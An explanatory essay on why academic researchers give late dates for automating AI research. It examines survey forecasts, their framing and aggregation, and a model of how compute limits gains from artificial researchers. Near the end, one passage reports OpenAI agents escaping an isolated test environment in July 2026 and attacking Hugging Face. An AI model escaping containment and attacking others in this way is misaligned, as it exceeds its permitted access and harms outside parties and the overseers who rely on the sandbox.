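# Why academic AI researchers doubt that AI research will soon be automated

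## What is doubted, and what counts as a reason

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to running experiments and judging the results, with little or no human input. AI companies already use their own systems for parts of this work, mostly coding and running experiments. When the rest will be automated matters more than it would for most occupations, because a system that does AI research could help build its own successor. AI researchers disagree by decades, both with each other and with the companies, about when the rest of the work will be automated.

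OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Surveyed researchers give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts collected in the fall of 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that within 19 years, or by about 2042, a machine could carry out a machine learning study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference. They gave the same chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

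The gap between 2028 and 2042 may partly reflect the age of the forecasts. They are three years old, and the 2047 date was already 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey in 2022. The two sides may also have different systems in mind, which would account for some of the gap. OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision, though Fortune (2026) reports that it could set its own research questions. In the survey, a person gives the machine a one-sentence question, and the machine must then finish the paper alone. Even allowing for these differences, the two sides probably still disagree, and the dates don't explain why.

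### Three claims

Someone who gives a late date may doubt any of three claims. The first is that scaling, or using existing methods with more computing power, more data and larger models, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The second is that AI systems will soon do AI research. The third is that once they do, AI will improve AI ever faster, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion.

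Doubt about scaling gets the most attention. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling would yield AGI, as The Decoder reported. But automating AI research may not require AGI, so the figure doesn't directly measure doubt about that. AI research happens mostly in software, and many experiments produce results quickly, whereas a drug discovery researcher may wait months or years for laboratory results. A system could therefore become a good AI researcher while staying poor at much else. Somebody could also think that scaling will fail and still expect a different method to automate AI research within a few years.

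A researcher can have little doubt that AI research will be automated and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, one of whom, Participant 6, held this combination of views. Participant 6, a research scientist at a leading AI company, expected AI to add to the supply of research labor and saw no sharp line between that and automation. But Participant 6 rejected the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement is absent today and one day somebody will get it working, and instead expected a gradual change that people would be able to watch happen.

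Grace and colleagues deliberately separated the two claims. They asked respondents to suppose that machines already outdid people at every task, and then to estimate the chance of explosive technological progress within the next two years. The median answer was 20%. Because the question assumed the machines already existed, a respondent who expected them in 2030 could still give that answer.

The same obstacle can also be a strong reason to doubt one claim and a weak reason to doubt another. Limits on computing power came up in 11 of the 25 interviews. A shortage of chips need not stop an AI system from doing what a human researcher does, since human researchers face the same shortage. It could well prevent an explosion, because a company with ten thousand artificial researchers would still have to queue their experiments on the hardware it has. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone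 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), an account of OpenAI's own data, likewise lists compute as a constraint that could become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Kinds of reason

Someone making a bottleneck argument names a specific obstacle and explains why it will hold progress back. For example, Participant 17, a PhD student, told Field and colleagues that a few research ideas matter far more than the rest, and that machine learning models will struggle to spot them because they tend to learn what is typical in their data. Spotting such ideas takes research taste, the ability to choose questions and experiments worth pursuing and to tell good ideas from bad.

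Base-rate caution is doubt based on how often similar predictions or projects have succeeded, rather than on a specific obstacle. A skeptic might argue that the field of AI has announced breakthroughs on this scale before and failed to deliver, so the promise for March 2028 will probably fail too. The academics among the interviewees described a professional culture in which people remember such failures.

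Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve of past progress into the future. The usual curve comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Participant 1, at a leading company, thought the horizon at a 50% success rate was doubling about every four months, and guessed that a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, was perhaps five doublings away. At that rate, five doublings would take 20 months, or until spring 2027 if counted from the interviews in August and September 2025.

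Base-rate caution and trend extrapolation both predict the future from a past record, so the forecast depends a lot on which record a person picks. Looking at decades of AI promises gives a late date, while looking at task lengths since 2024 gives an early one. Past objections to AI progress also provide a base rate, and it favors the companies. Participant 10, who used to work at one of them, recalled the objections people had raised in earlier years and said that these "just turned out to be false." A bottleneck argument is easier to check and to refute because it makes a claim about the research itself and gives a cause for the trend to slow.

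### Late dates with no reason behind them

A demanding definition can produce a late date that reflects no view about AI research. The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and respondents expected machines to need 17 years to become able to do that task alone. A researcher who thinks that machines will do AI research by 2030 and wire houses by 2045 would therefore have to answer 2045 or later to the HLMI question. A reader who took that answer for a forecast about AI research would be off by at least 15 years.

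Full automation of labor (FAOL), the survey's other measure of general human-level performance, is the point when machines could take over every occupation. The 50% date for it was 2116, about 70 years after the date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Respondents may have understood the definitions differently, for instance by including physical work in occupations but not in tasks. The FAOL question also followed questions about particular occupations, and thinking about actual jobs may have led people to give later dates.

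The wording of a question can change a forecast date even when the definition stays the same. To measure this framing effect, the survey gave a random half of respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach each. It gave the other half numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. Because respondents were assigned at random, differences in knowledge or argument can't explain the gap. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. The 17-year gap between the versions is longer than the 14 years between OpenAI's target and the survey's date for a machine-written paper, though the comparison is loose because the two gaps concern different milestones.

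Early dates deserve the same suspicion. In their interviews, Field and colleagues defined AI systems for AI R&D automation as systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. They cite an older definition that requires the systems to be able to substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. A coding assistant might meet the looser definition today, so a forecaster using that definition could give a very early date without expecting anyone to lose their job.

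### Four questions for a stated reason

When somebody does give a reason for a late date, four questions help to show how much of an argument it contains.

1. Does the person name an obstacle?
2. Do they explain why present methods will not remove it?
3. Do they explain why AI research needs it out of the way?
4. Do they name an observation that would show that it is gone?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the argument is a full bottleneck argument. It can still be wrong, and a cautious forecaster who names no obstacle can still turn out to be right, because the questions only measure how much there is to examine.

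Many of the interviewees thought that AI systems lack creativity, but that term is too broad to identify a specific obstacle. Two of them narrowed it down to validation. They said that a machine can produce research ideas in bulk, and that the hard part is rejecting the bad ones. A researcher could build a test of how well AI systems do this.

Answering the question about present methods requires a mechanism. Participant 3, at a leading company, could see no limit to self-improvement "other than maybe data," which this participant thought sets the ceiling. Anyone who wanted to argue from this that automation will come late would also have to explain why the companies cannot collect or generate the data they lack.

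Doubts about AI in general often don't establish that AI research needs the ability AI is said to lack. The AAAI report has a chapter on embodied AI, the study of machines that perceive and act in the physical world. The panel argues there that a system that only takes in text or video cannot learn to act for itself in the world, because the common sense it would need comes from interaction. The panel has identified an obstacle and explained it, but the chapter is about intelligence at large, and AI research happens mostly on computers. To use the argument as a reason to doubt that AI research will soon be automated, someone would have to identify the part of an AI researcher's work that a machine without a body can't do.

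Field and colleagues often asked participants what evidence would change their minds. Milestones or evidence of this sort came up in 22 of the 25 transcripts. Participant 21, who works at a large technology company, gave a usable answer. This participant would perhaps agree that an intelligence explosion was closer if models improved on a benchmark of judging research ideas in areas whose papers they had not trained on. A doubter who can't name any such evidence can raise a new objection each time a system overcomes the previous one.

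### Who the academics are

None of the three main sources on researchers' opinions is a poll of academics alone. For the survey with the 2047 date, Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences or in one journal, if they could find an address. People at companies publish there too, so the survey's dates reflect the views of published researchers, wherever they work. About 15% of those who received the invitation responded. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% in both academia and industry, so the employer made little difference on at least one question. However, industry is a much wider group than the few leading labs.

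The AAAI survey comes closer to a survey of academics. Of its 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate research environment. About a fifth were students. The association's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, selected a different group of 24 experienced researchers to write the report. Most of them hold university posts, and a few work at companies such as Microsoft and Sony. None of the listed panel members is from xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the five companies that Field and colleagues count as the frontier. A finding from "the AAAI report" may therefore be the opinion of the 24 panel members or of the 475 survey respondents, and the two groups may disagree.

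Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and the rest were at other companies and nonprofits. The sample was not random. Some participants had written papers about recursive self-improvement, some had been active in related workshops, and others were personally recommended. So the nine academics have probably thought about the matter more than most of their colleagues have (Participant 17 doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all). Not all nine were doubters. Participant 13, one of the professors, pictured automation as a huge search through the choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

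## The 2023 Expert Survey: when researchers expect AI to do AI research

The dates 2042 and 2047 come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023 with academics in Bonn and Oxford. It followed two very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The timing questions collected years and probabilities, not reasons, so the answers alone can't explain why researchers expect automation late. They do show how far a date can shift when only the question changes.

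The organizers took about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' own page on the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they found email addresses for 92% of these people. The 15% response rate is based on the 18,459 addresses that worked. The organizers offered each respondent $50 because a pilot had shown that people answer much more often when they are paid.

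To avoid attracting people with strong views, Grace and colleagues told recipients only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. That seems to have worked, since just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. So most of the dates come from people who had not thought very hard about the question before, and who answered many questions in about 16 minutes.

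No respondent answered every question. Each was asked about four tasks drawn at random from a list of 39, so each task has only about 250 estimates. The HLMI question has 1,714 usable answers, and the questions about jobs, including FAOL, have 774. The forecast that a machine will write a publishable paper by 2042 therefore rests on estimates from about 250 researchers, not thousands.

### What respondents were dating

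Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a top lab could get a machine to do it in under a year if it chose to. A task can therefore be feasible for years before a machine does it, if no lab chooses to work on it.

Three of the tasks are pieces of AI research. The easiest is fine-tuning a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Given a one-sentence description, the machine must "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans", and the fine-tuned model must score better on a benchmark chosen beforehand. Respondents gave this at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028.

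In the next task, the machine must replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference, again without help. The replication must meet the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an existing program for checking published results. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance that machines will be able to do this by 2035, 12 years after the survey.

The 2042 date comes from the third task. The machine is given a one-sentence question and must "conduct a study that would inform the answer to that question" and write it up in a paper "of a quality that could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference". A person still picks the question, so a machine could pass without any research taste.

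| What machines must be able to do | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open model so that its benchmark score rises | by 2028 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 2035 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a publishable paper | 2042 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2047 |
| Do the job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply than people | between 2050 and 2116 |
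| Do every job better and more cheaply than people (FAOL) | 2116 |

Respondents gave most of the 39 tasks much earlier dates than writing a paper. They gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues wrote "all but four" in the January 2024 preprint, although they listed six exceptions, and corrected the count in the October 2025 journal version. The six are replicating a study, writing a paper, wiring a house, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years), solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years), and working out the equations that govern a virtual world by spending time in it (12 years). Except for wiring a house, all of these are research tasks. So respondents seem to have thought research was especially hard, although the question gave them no place to explain why.

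The survey's closest question to the automation of AI research as a whole is about the job of "AI researcher", since that job includes choosing what to research. Grace and colleagues plot the forecast on a chart without printing the year, but the chart is in date order, and AI researcher comes after the famous open problem, which respondents expected AI to solve in 2050, and before FAOL. Respondents skipped one version of this question more often than any other question in the survey. About 90% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% for other questions.

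Respondents predicted a later date for automating this job than for HLMI, even though HLMI already covers every task an AI researcher does. They also predicted a later date for surgeons, so the lateness isn't peculiar to AI research, as it might be if respondents were thinking of some part of the job that doesn't break down into tasks, such as deciding what a lab should work on next. Different people answered the questions about tasks and about jobs, and those asked about jobs generally gave later dates.

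### How many answers become one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. For example, a respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50, which were the median answers among people asked the question in that form. Deriving the single year 2047 from about 1,700 such triples takes three steps.

1. For each respondent, fit a smooth curve to the three points. The curve gives that person's probability for every year. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%.
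2. For each year, average the probabilities across all respondents.
3. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The fit in the first step is only approximate. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches, so it usually can't match three points exactly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found some large errors. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, the overall dates hardly changed when he used a more flexible curve that passes through all three points.

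Averaging matters much more. Suppose only two people answer, both with exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma curve. Ann's 50% date is 10 years away, so her probability after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10). Ben's is 100 years away, so his is 1 − 2^(−t/100). Their average reaches 50% at about 26 years, when 2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1. Ann's probability is then 84% and Ben's is 16%. The result would be reported as experts expecting the event in 26 years, though neither gave that date and both would reject it.

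The real answers look much like Ann's and Ben's. When Adamczewski plotted how likely each respondent thought FAOL would be by 2080 or 2100, the answers fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The 50% date of 2116 falls between the two groups' views. Opinions on HLMI are less divided but still vary widely. Pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers, he found that the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

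A few extreme answers can distort an average of the years people gave. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", and Grace and colleagues entered these as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance is about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" in every hundred answers would be enough to produce that. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because a person who says "never" contributes a probability of zero to each year's average. Grace and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the choice of 100 million.

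Averaging probabilities lets the most doubtful respondents hold down the far end of the curve for a very long time. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the chance of FAOL did not reach 80% until 2843. He preferred to take the median probability in each year and pool the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He says he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Still, the 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 without any respondent changing an answer, so I would not put much weight on any single year from this survey.

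### What the wording does

The two versions of the HLMI question, which put the 50% date 17 and 34 years away after curve fitting, differ just as much in the raw answers. Adamczewski reports that people asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 50%. The same thing happened with ordinary jobs. Respondents asked for a probability typically gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for the year of a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

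Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 and 2022 that asking about fixed years produces later forecasts. The forecast for the machine-written paper combines both versions of the question, so the format probably makes it somewhat later. When respondents named the years themselves, the HLMI forecast was 17 years, compared with 24 for the two versions combined. Shrinking the paper forecast in the same proportion gives a rough estimate of 13 to 14 years instead of 19, or about 2037. That is still nine years after OpenAI's target, so the format probably can't explain the whole disagreement.

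The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, about 70 years, and it has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues offer another explanation for it: only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Somebody who feared a war or a long ban on AI research could therefore consistently give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI. Respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their staff, although they were told to think about feasibility. In the last job question before FAOL, they had to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which probably pushed their dates for all jobs later still.

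A third estimate is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each person's answer in a straight line gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level. This is a crude extrapolation, and human-level performance in one area isn't the same as HLMI.

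This matters most for the question about the job of AI researcher, which belongs to a group of questions that all drew late dates. The forecast of after 2050 for that job is therefore weak evidence that respondents doubted the automation of AI research in particular. The 2042 date for the paper is better evidence, because the task is concrete and has a stated standard, and because respondents dated it well after most of the other tasks they were asked about in the same format.

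### Academics and company researchers

Neither version of the paper gives separate timing forecasts for academics and people in industry. Grace and colleagues break the HLMI dates down by where respondents took their first degree, how long they had worked in the field and how often other researchers cite them. People who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, while experience and citations made no significant difference.

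The survey offers one piece of indirect evidence on whether academic and industry researchers answered differently. The organizers looked up public information about a random sample of 369 respondents, including whether each worked in industry or academia, and compared it with their beliefs about HLMI. They report that most of these characteristics had no significant association with the answers. This check might have revealed a very large difference between academics and industry researchers, but with such a small sample it could easily have missed a moderate one.

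In the same check, people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among a sample of those who didn't reply, so the results lean towards academia. The contrast between late academic dates and early company dates therefore comes from comparing the survey with company announcements. Nobody has found it by comparing academic and industry respondents' answers to the same timing question.

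### How the dates have moved

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came 13 years closer in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was released. Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 39 tasks, 32 appeared in both 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that 21 of these had earlier dates and 11 had later ones, with an average shift of one year. Of the 18 tasks also included in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023 than they had then. So researchers haven't simply underestimated progress and then corrected themselves.

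The expected automation date for AI researchers moved more than the date for any other job on the list. AI Impacts says in its summary that respondents expected full automation of the job a quarter of a century earlier than in 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the change statistically for the half of respondents who named years. After they excluded the most extreme answers, the average date for AI researchers had come 22 years closer, with a margin of error from 9 to 35 years. The dates for truck drivers and for proving publishable theorems had not moved. Perhaps researchers had begun to use language models in their own work and could now picture a machine doing it. Whatever the cause, an opinion that shifted by two decades in fourteen months probably did not rest on a firm view of what stands in the way of automation.

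The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues, and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analyzed 1,580 responses. The forecast date for HLMI had moved another five years closer and the date for FAOL another 18, which left the two 56 years apart.

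According to Portfolio, the organizers think the sample contains too few researchers from the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey recruits. If so, the survey increasingly misses the people closest to the most advanced systems, just as their opinion becomes most relevant. The 2042 date for HLMI was also 21 months old when it was published, so it doesn't reflect researchers' views of the systems released since the survey.

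In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller online poll of 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% said AI could already speed up its own development with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. The poll is too small, and its question too different, to compare its results with the 2042 date.

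### Forecasts and outcomes

Three years is a short time to judge forecasts that mostly run to the 2030s and beyond. One event also can't easily refute a 50% date, because about half of the events a good forecaster predicts should happen before their 50% dates. And a forecast with a late 50% date can still include a real chance of early arrival. The forecast that gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

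AI could probably already do some of the tasks when respondents dated them. Grace and colleagues kept every task from the 2016 list, whether or not they thought machines could already do it. One task was to write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, which ChatGPT could do before the survey began. Half of the respondents had no proper way to say that a task was already feasible, because the earliest year they could comment on was ten years away. They could only answer 100% for that year, and the fitted curve then had to place the event somewhere in the decade. The dates for the easiest tasks are therefore probably too late.

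Mathematics is a better test. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing as well by 2033 as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for university students. In July 2024, nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Grace and colleagues note that a widely read annual review of the field had listed competition mathematics among AI's weaknesses only three months earlier. A silver medal in a school contest doesn't meet the Putnam standard, but it is a good part of the way there, and AI reached that level nine years before 2033.

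Respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2033 a machine, working alone from a one-sentence instruction, could find and fix a security flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, with about 700 agents taking part. A repair, unlike an attack, must also leave everything else working, but both require finding weaknesses, and this attack came seven years before 2033.

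Neither case is much evidence about when a machine will write a research paper. A system can attempt a proof or a break-in many times and find out at once whether it has succeeded. Whether a study helps answer a research question is a matter of judgment, and reviewers at the leading conferences often disagree about it. Someone who accepts that machines have beaten the forecasts in mathematics could therefore still defend the 2042 forecast for the paper. That would be a bottleneck argument, which the survey respondents did not have to make when they gave their forecasts.

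## The 2023 Expert Survey: what its other questions suggest about reasons

The forecast dates came without reasons, but earlier rounds of the survey let respondents write some. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the previous round, has an optional box after the HLMI question, headed "Which considerations were important in your answers to this question?" The same box follows the questions about jobs, including the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows the same wording in the first round, though most people in 2016 never saw it. The software displayed the box after the HLMI question only to people whose random number was above 30 and no higher than 40, which was about one respondent in ten if the numbers ran evenly up to 100.

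AI Impacts describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones, so respondents probably had the box again. The 2023 survey did include some free-response questions, since Grace and colleagues exclude them when calculating how often people skipped a question. But their journal article, which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports no written answers about the considerations behind a date. The only written answers about timing that they count are names of jobs.

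*What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (Grace, 2017) discusses some written answers from 2016 about the misunderstandings of AI research that respondents saw behind other people's worries about AI. Those answers concern risk, and a researcher who thinks the public misunderstands AI could expect it to automate research in five years or in fifty. The published results therefore can't show directly why respondents gave late dates. AI Impacts has released the anonymized data, and a count of any written reasons in it would be better evidence than the rest of this section.

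Some respondents may have had no reason they could state. Grace and colleagues call their results judgment-based forecasts, meaning that the forecasts rest on expert opinion and need not come from an explicit model. Forecasters who build explicit models have to state their assumptions, but they don't agree any more closely. Grace and colleagues cite a review of such models in which the median dates for general or transformative AI range from 2052 to beyond 3000.

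AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 44% of 671 respondents answered "Not much", 46% "A moderate amount" and only 10% "A lot". Yet the forecasts varied widely, so many respondents must have misjudged what their colleagues think, which suggests they had rarely argued with them about it. In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts followed this question with "If you disagree, why do you think that is?", and the answers would have been the survey's closest thing to a list of objections.

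### The last jobs to go

Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated into the job families of O*NET, an American classification of occupations. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, media and sports with 39. Even 91 is small next to the 774 usable forecasts of full automation from the same group, so respondents did not agree on a last job.

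AI researchers may well think that research is the hardest thing to automate, which would fit both the top two categories and the late dates they gave for writing papers and proving theorems. But their answers to this question were job titles, which don't show what obstacles they had in mind. Someone who wrote "mathematician" may have been thinking of the taste needed to pick a worthwhile problem or the difficulty of finding a long proof, and someone who wrote "nurse" of dexterity or patients' trust, although the instructions were to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human.

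The respondents also work in computing. Their opinion carries some weight because they know which parts of the job are difficult, but people in many occupations probably see difficulties in their own work that they overlook in other people's. The order of the questions may also have influenced their answers. Just before naming a last job, respondents had given dates for four occupations, and the fourth in the 2022 questionnaire was AI researcher. Surgeon was also on the list, which may have made them think of healthcare.

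Respondents asked about building a payment website from scratch, both front end and back end, gave machines at least an even chance of doing it by 2028. So those who chose computing probably weren't thinking of writing code. They may have been thinking of the parts of the job that a specification doesn't cover, such as deciding what to build or study. That would be the start of a bottleneck argument, but a count of job titles doesn't show how many respondents would have made it.

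These opinions were also not very stable. Among respondents who named years, the average date for the last job to be automated moved about 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after Grace and colleagues excluded the most extreme answers. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 5 to 59 years.

### Whether progress had disappointed them

Base-rate caution could come from a researcher's personal experience of watching progress fall short for years. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide their time in their own area of AI into two halves and say which half had seen faster progress. In 2023, 60% chose the second half and 17% the first. The typical respondent had spent five years in their area.

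Most of these respondents had therefore seen progress speed up, and half had been in their area for five years or less. If they were cautious because AI had disappointed people before, many must have learned about those disappointments from older colleagues or books. Such caution can still be justified, since forecasters can take into account failures they didn't live through. But the respondents' own careers can't fully explain the late dates they gave.

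### What respondents thought had driven progress

Another question bears more directly on how respondents think AI research works. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs, taken one at a time: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

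According to the respondents, a smaller fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. They also note that the answers were fairly even across the five inputs, which counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. The journal version omits both points but keeps the finding about computing costs.

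That ranking is less informative than it looks, because the five cuts were not the same size. In its questionnaires, AI Impacts stated that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 and asked respondents to imagine that it had fallen only by a factor of 5. A given budget would then have bought a quarter as much computing. Grace and colleagues correctly describe this as falling "around half as far on a log scale", but the question about researchers uses an ordinary half, with 500 people instead of 1,000.

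Suppose a respondent thinks that computing and researchers matter equally, and that progress grows with the square root of each. To be consistent, they would answer that cutting computing to a quarter reduces progress by 50%, since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, and that halving the number of researchers reduces it by about 29%, since the square root of 1/2 is about 0.71. These answers would make computing look much more important, even though the respondent considers the two equally important.

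The example answers printed with the questions may have widened the difference. In the computing question, AI Impacts gave 75 as the example answer for someone who thinks progress is proportional to what money buys. The corresponding example in the question about researchers was 50, and the questions on datasets, funding and algorithms gave only 20 as an example. Grace and colleagues also received more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected for every input, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question. So the survey gives at best weak support for the claim that researchers' effort matters less than computing power.

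### How computing power limits the gain from artificial researchers

The claim is still important for judging what automation would achieve. If adding researchers does little for progress, a large supply of artificial researchers would speed it up only modestly. AI research also needs experiments, which require chips.

In a ten-week project, researchers might spend six weeks reading, writing code and interpreting results, and four weeks waiting for computing runs to finish. If AI systems made the labor ten times faster, the six weeks would shrink to 0.6, but the waiting would still take four. The project would then take 4.6 weeks, making research about 2.2 times faster. Even if the labor took no time, the project would still take four weeks, so research could never become more than 2.5 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program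 runs when only part of it is sped up.

The artificial researchers also run on chips, which may be the ones the experiments need. If running them took half of the lab's computing power, the experiments would take eight weeks instead of four, and the whole project would take 8.6 weeks, only 14% less than before. If the lab instead doubled the computing power available for experiments, the project would take 2.6 weeks, almost four times as fast as before.

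All of this assumes that researchers can't shorten the wait for experiments, but they might be able to. A lab with plenty of labor could choose its experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models first, or rewrite its software so that each run finishes sooner. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. Cars and drivers are complements, for example, because a taxi firm can't replace missing cars with extra drivers. The question for AI research is how well thinking can replace experiments.

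Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing, a lab that wants to keep its costs down will raise its ratio of labor to computing by σ percent. A standard formula then gives the speed of research for any amount of labor L and computing C, both measured relative to today:

speed = (0.6 × L^ρ + 0.4 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

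The weights 0.6 and 0.4 come from the example. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to the one for the ten-week project. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^0.6 × C^0.4. The table varies labor and keeps computing fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Progress lost with half the labor | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the ten-week project) | 38% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
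| 1 | 34% | 4.0 times | 63 times |
| 2 | 32% | 5.3 times | 375 times |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 30% | 6.4 times | 600 times |

If σ is below 1, the speed has a ceiling, however much labor is added. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, and a thousandfold increase in labor has a very large effect. So people who agree about how labs divide their time today can disagree by a factor of more than 200 about how much a huge supply of artificial researchers would increase the speed.

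The table also shows why the survey's question about halving inputs can't settle the matter. The answers that fit the four cases range from 30% to 38%, which is too narrow a range to expect quick estimates to distinguish them. An answer of "35" could be consistent with believing that artificial researchers would double the speed of progress or that they would multiply it by hundreds. Halving the number of human researchers is a small change, and automation would be a very large one in the other direction.

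Whether σ is above or below 1 probably depends on the kind of research. Thought can replace a good deal of computing when small experiments predict what will happen in large ones, because a lab can then run many small tests and only a few large ones. It can't replace much when an idea works on small models but fails on large ones, because the only way to find out is to train a large model. σ might also fall as labor grows, because the first extra researchers could remove obvious waste from a lab's experiments and later ones would find less to remove.

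### Whether automation would make progress explosive

The 2023 survey's three questions about an intelligence explosion are more directly relevant. AI Impacts put each question to a separate group of about 300 people. One group read an argument that if AI systems did "nearly all research and development", the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

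The median answer was "about even chance", which stood for 41–60%, but more respondents rated the argument unlikely or quite unlikely (47%) than likely or quite likely (29%). The chart in the journal version prints the percentage labels in reverse, with "quite likely" next to 0–20%, so it could give readers the opposite impression.

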